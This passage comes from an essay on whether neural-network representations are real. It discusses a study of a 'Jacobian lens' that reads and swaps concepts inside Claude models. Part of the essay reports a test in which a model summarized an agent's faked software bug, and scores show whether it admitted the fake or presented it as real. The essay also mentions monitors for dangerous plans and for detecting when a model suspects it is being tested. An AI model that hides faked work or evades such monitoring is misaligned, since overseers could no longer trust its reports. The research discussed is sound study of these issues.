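A study from July 2026 gives the realist a better case. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for states that a model is ready to put into words. At each layer they measured how a small change in the activations affects the model's final layer, at that point in the text and later, and averaged this over 1,000 passages. Leaving out a step that rescales the numbers, the score for a word is

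score(word) = u · (J h)

where h is the list of activations, J is the table of average effects, and u is the set of weights that the model uses to score that word for output. The researchers called this the *Jacobian lens*. The lens has two advantages over an ordinary probe. Nobody trains it on labeled examples, so it has no labels to memorize. It also applies the same linear translation to every sentence, so it cannot invent a new one for each case.

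The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is," the model answered "8," and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the activation along the "spider" direction with an equal amount along the "ant" direction, the model answered "6." Across 50 such questions, the model gave the answer that fit the new word 70 percent of the time after the replacement.

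To test whether these directions mattered more than others, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each unspoken concept without using the lens, then split it into a part made of the lens's word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer on 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28 percent of trials, and on only 6 percent when the researchers held the word part fixed. Most of what a probe might read about the concept therefore had little effect on this reasoning.

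Another experiment shows how much use depends on the task. The model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever it then had to do. The researchers exchanged "Spanish" for "French" and compared the results:

| Task | Without the exchange | With the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
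| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through | notices an inserted French sentence | still notices it |

Results were much the same across eight passages. The altered state also meets Harding's misrepresentation criterion, because it represented the passage incorrectly and this error explains the wrong answers.

Harding says that a state represents something relative to a task. Yetman objects that a representation should help explain behavior across many tasks, as a map of Toronto helps with any trip through the city. The "Spanish" state helped with several tasks, as Yetman would expect, but the model continued the passage without relying on it. So we have to name the tasks when we say what the state does.

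The strongest evidence came from testing whether teaching a model what to say about its conduct changes that conduct, as it should if the model reasons with the same states it would use to speak. The researchers trained a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to state ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model summarized its progress after a record in which an agent had faked a software bug. On a scale from 0 for admitting the fake to 1 for presenting it as real, training lowered the model's average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. In a second test, on deceptive instructions, removing such directions undid only part of the improvement.

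Gurnee and colleagues claim less than their title might suggest. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it, but they take no position on whether models have experiences. They describe the lens as approximate and incomplete, and it mostly finds concepts that have a single-token name. It can list "spider," "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related, and some of its lists made no sense to the researchers. It finds almost no readable concepts in the first third of the layers, and they don't know whether this reflects the model or a failure of the lens. They also do not think that monitoring the workspace would be enough to catch every dangerous plan.

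Outsiders cannot inspect Claude's activations, so replication matters. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains responses invited by Anthropic. One commentator, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on a model whose weights are public. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the workspace in the brain, called the finding a landmark but listed differences between the brain and the model. Their theory predicts that the brain's workspace has its own type of cell, whereas the model's workspace consists of directions in units that also have other functions.

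### Is prediction and control enough?

An instrumentalist can accept all of these results without believing in a workspace. An engineer can use the lens to check whether a model suspects it is being tested, and can swap one word for another to change an answer. Méloux and colleagues themselves suggest that this may be enough, and that an explanation need not be unique to be useful. Tolman's critics could ask what a rat's expectation was, apart from the behavior it summarized. The instrumentalist's position is stronger for networks, because researchers can observe both the activations and the effects of changing them. Once a theory summarizes all of these, there is very little else it could be right or wrong about.

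The realist's best answer is that realism gives us reasons to expect particular results from experiments nobody has run yet. Someone who thinks a direction represents truth has a reason to expect it to work on negated statements, in other languages and on new subjects, while someone who regards it as a summary of six sets of statements has no particular reason to. The realist's hypothesis can fail in more ways, as it did for the first truth probes, so its successes are better evidence. Gurnee and colleagues would have had little reason to try their training method if they had thought the lens was only a convenient display.

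A representation has a good claim to be real for the tasks and inputs on which it has passed tests that its rivals would have failed. By this standard, the "Spanish" state is real when the model names a Spanish author, but there is no evidence that it does anything when the model simply continues the passage. This standard does not require every network to have a single correct description. If two accounts agree about every activation and every intervention, as the two accounts of the hand-built network nearly do, it may not matter which one we choose. If they disagree about the result of a possible experiment, researchers can run that experiment to decide between them.

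The truth direction has a weaker claim to count as real until someone shows that it tracks truth rather than common belief. If it tracks common belief, a lie detector based on it could flag a model for correcting a popular mistake and miss cases where the model repeats such a mistake but could have corrected it.
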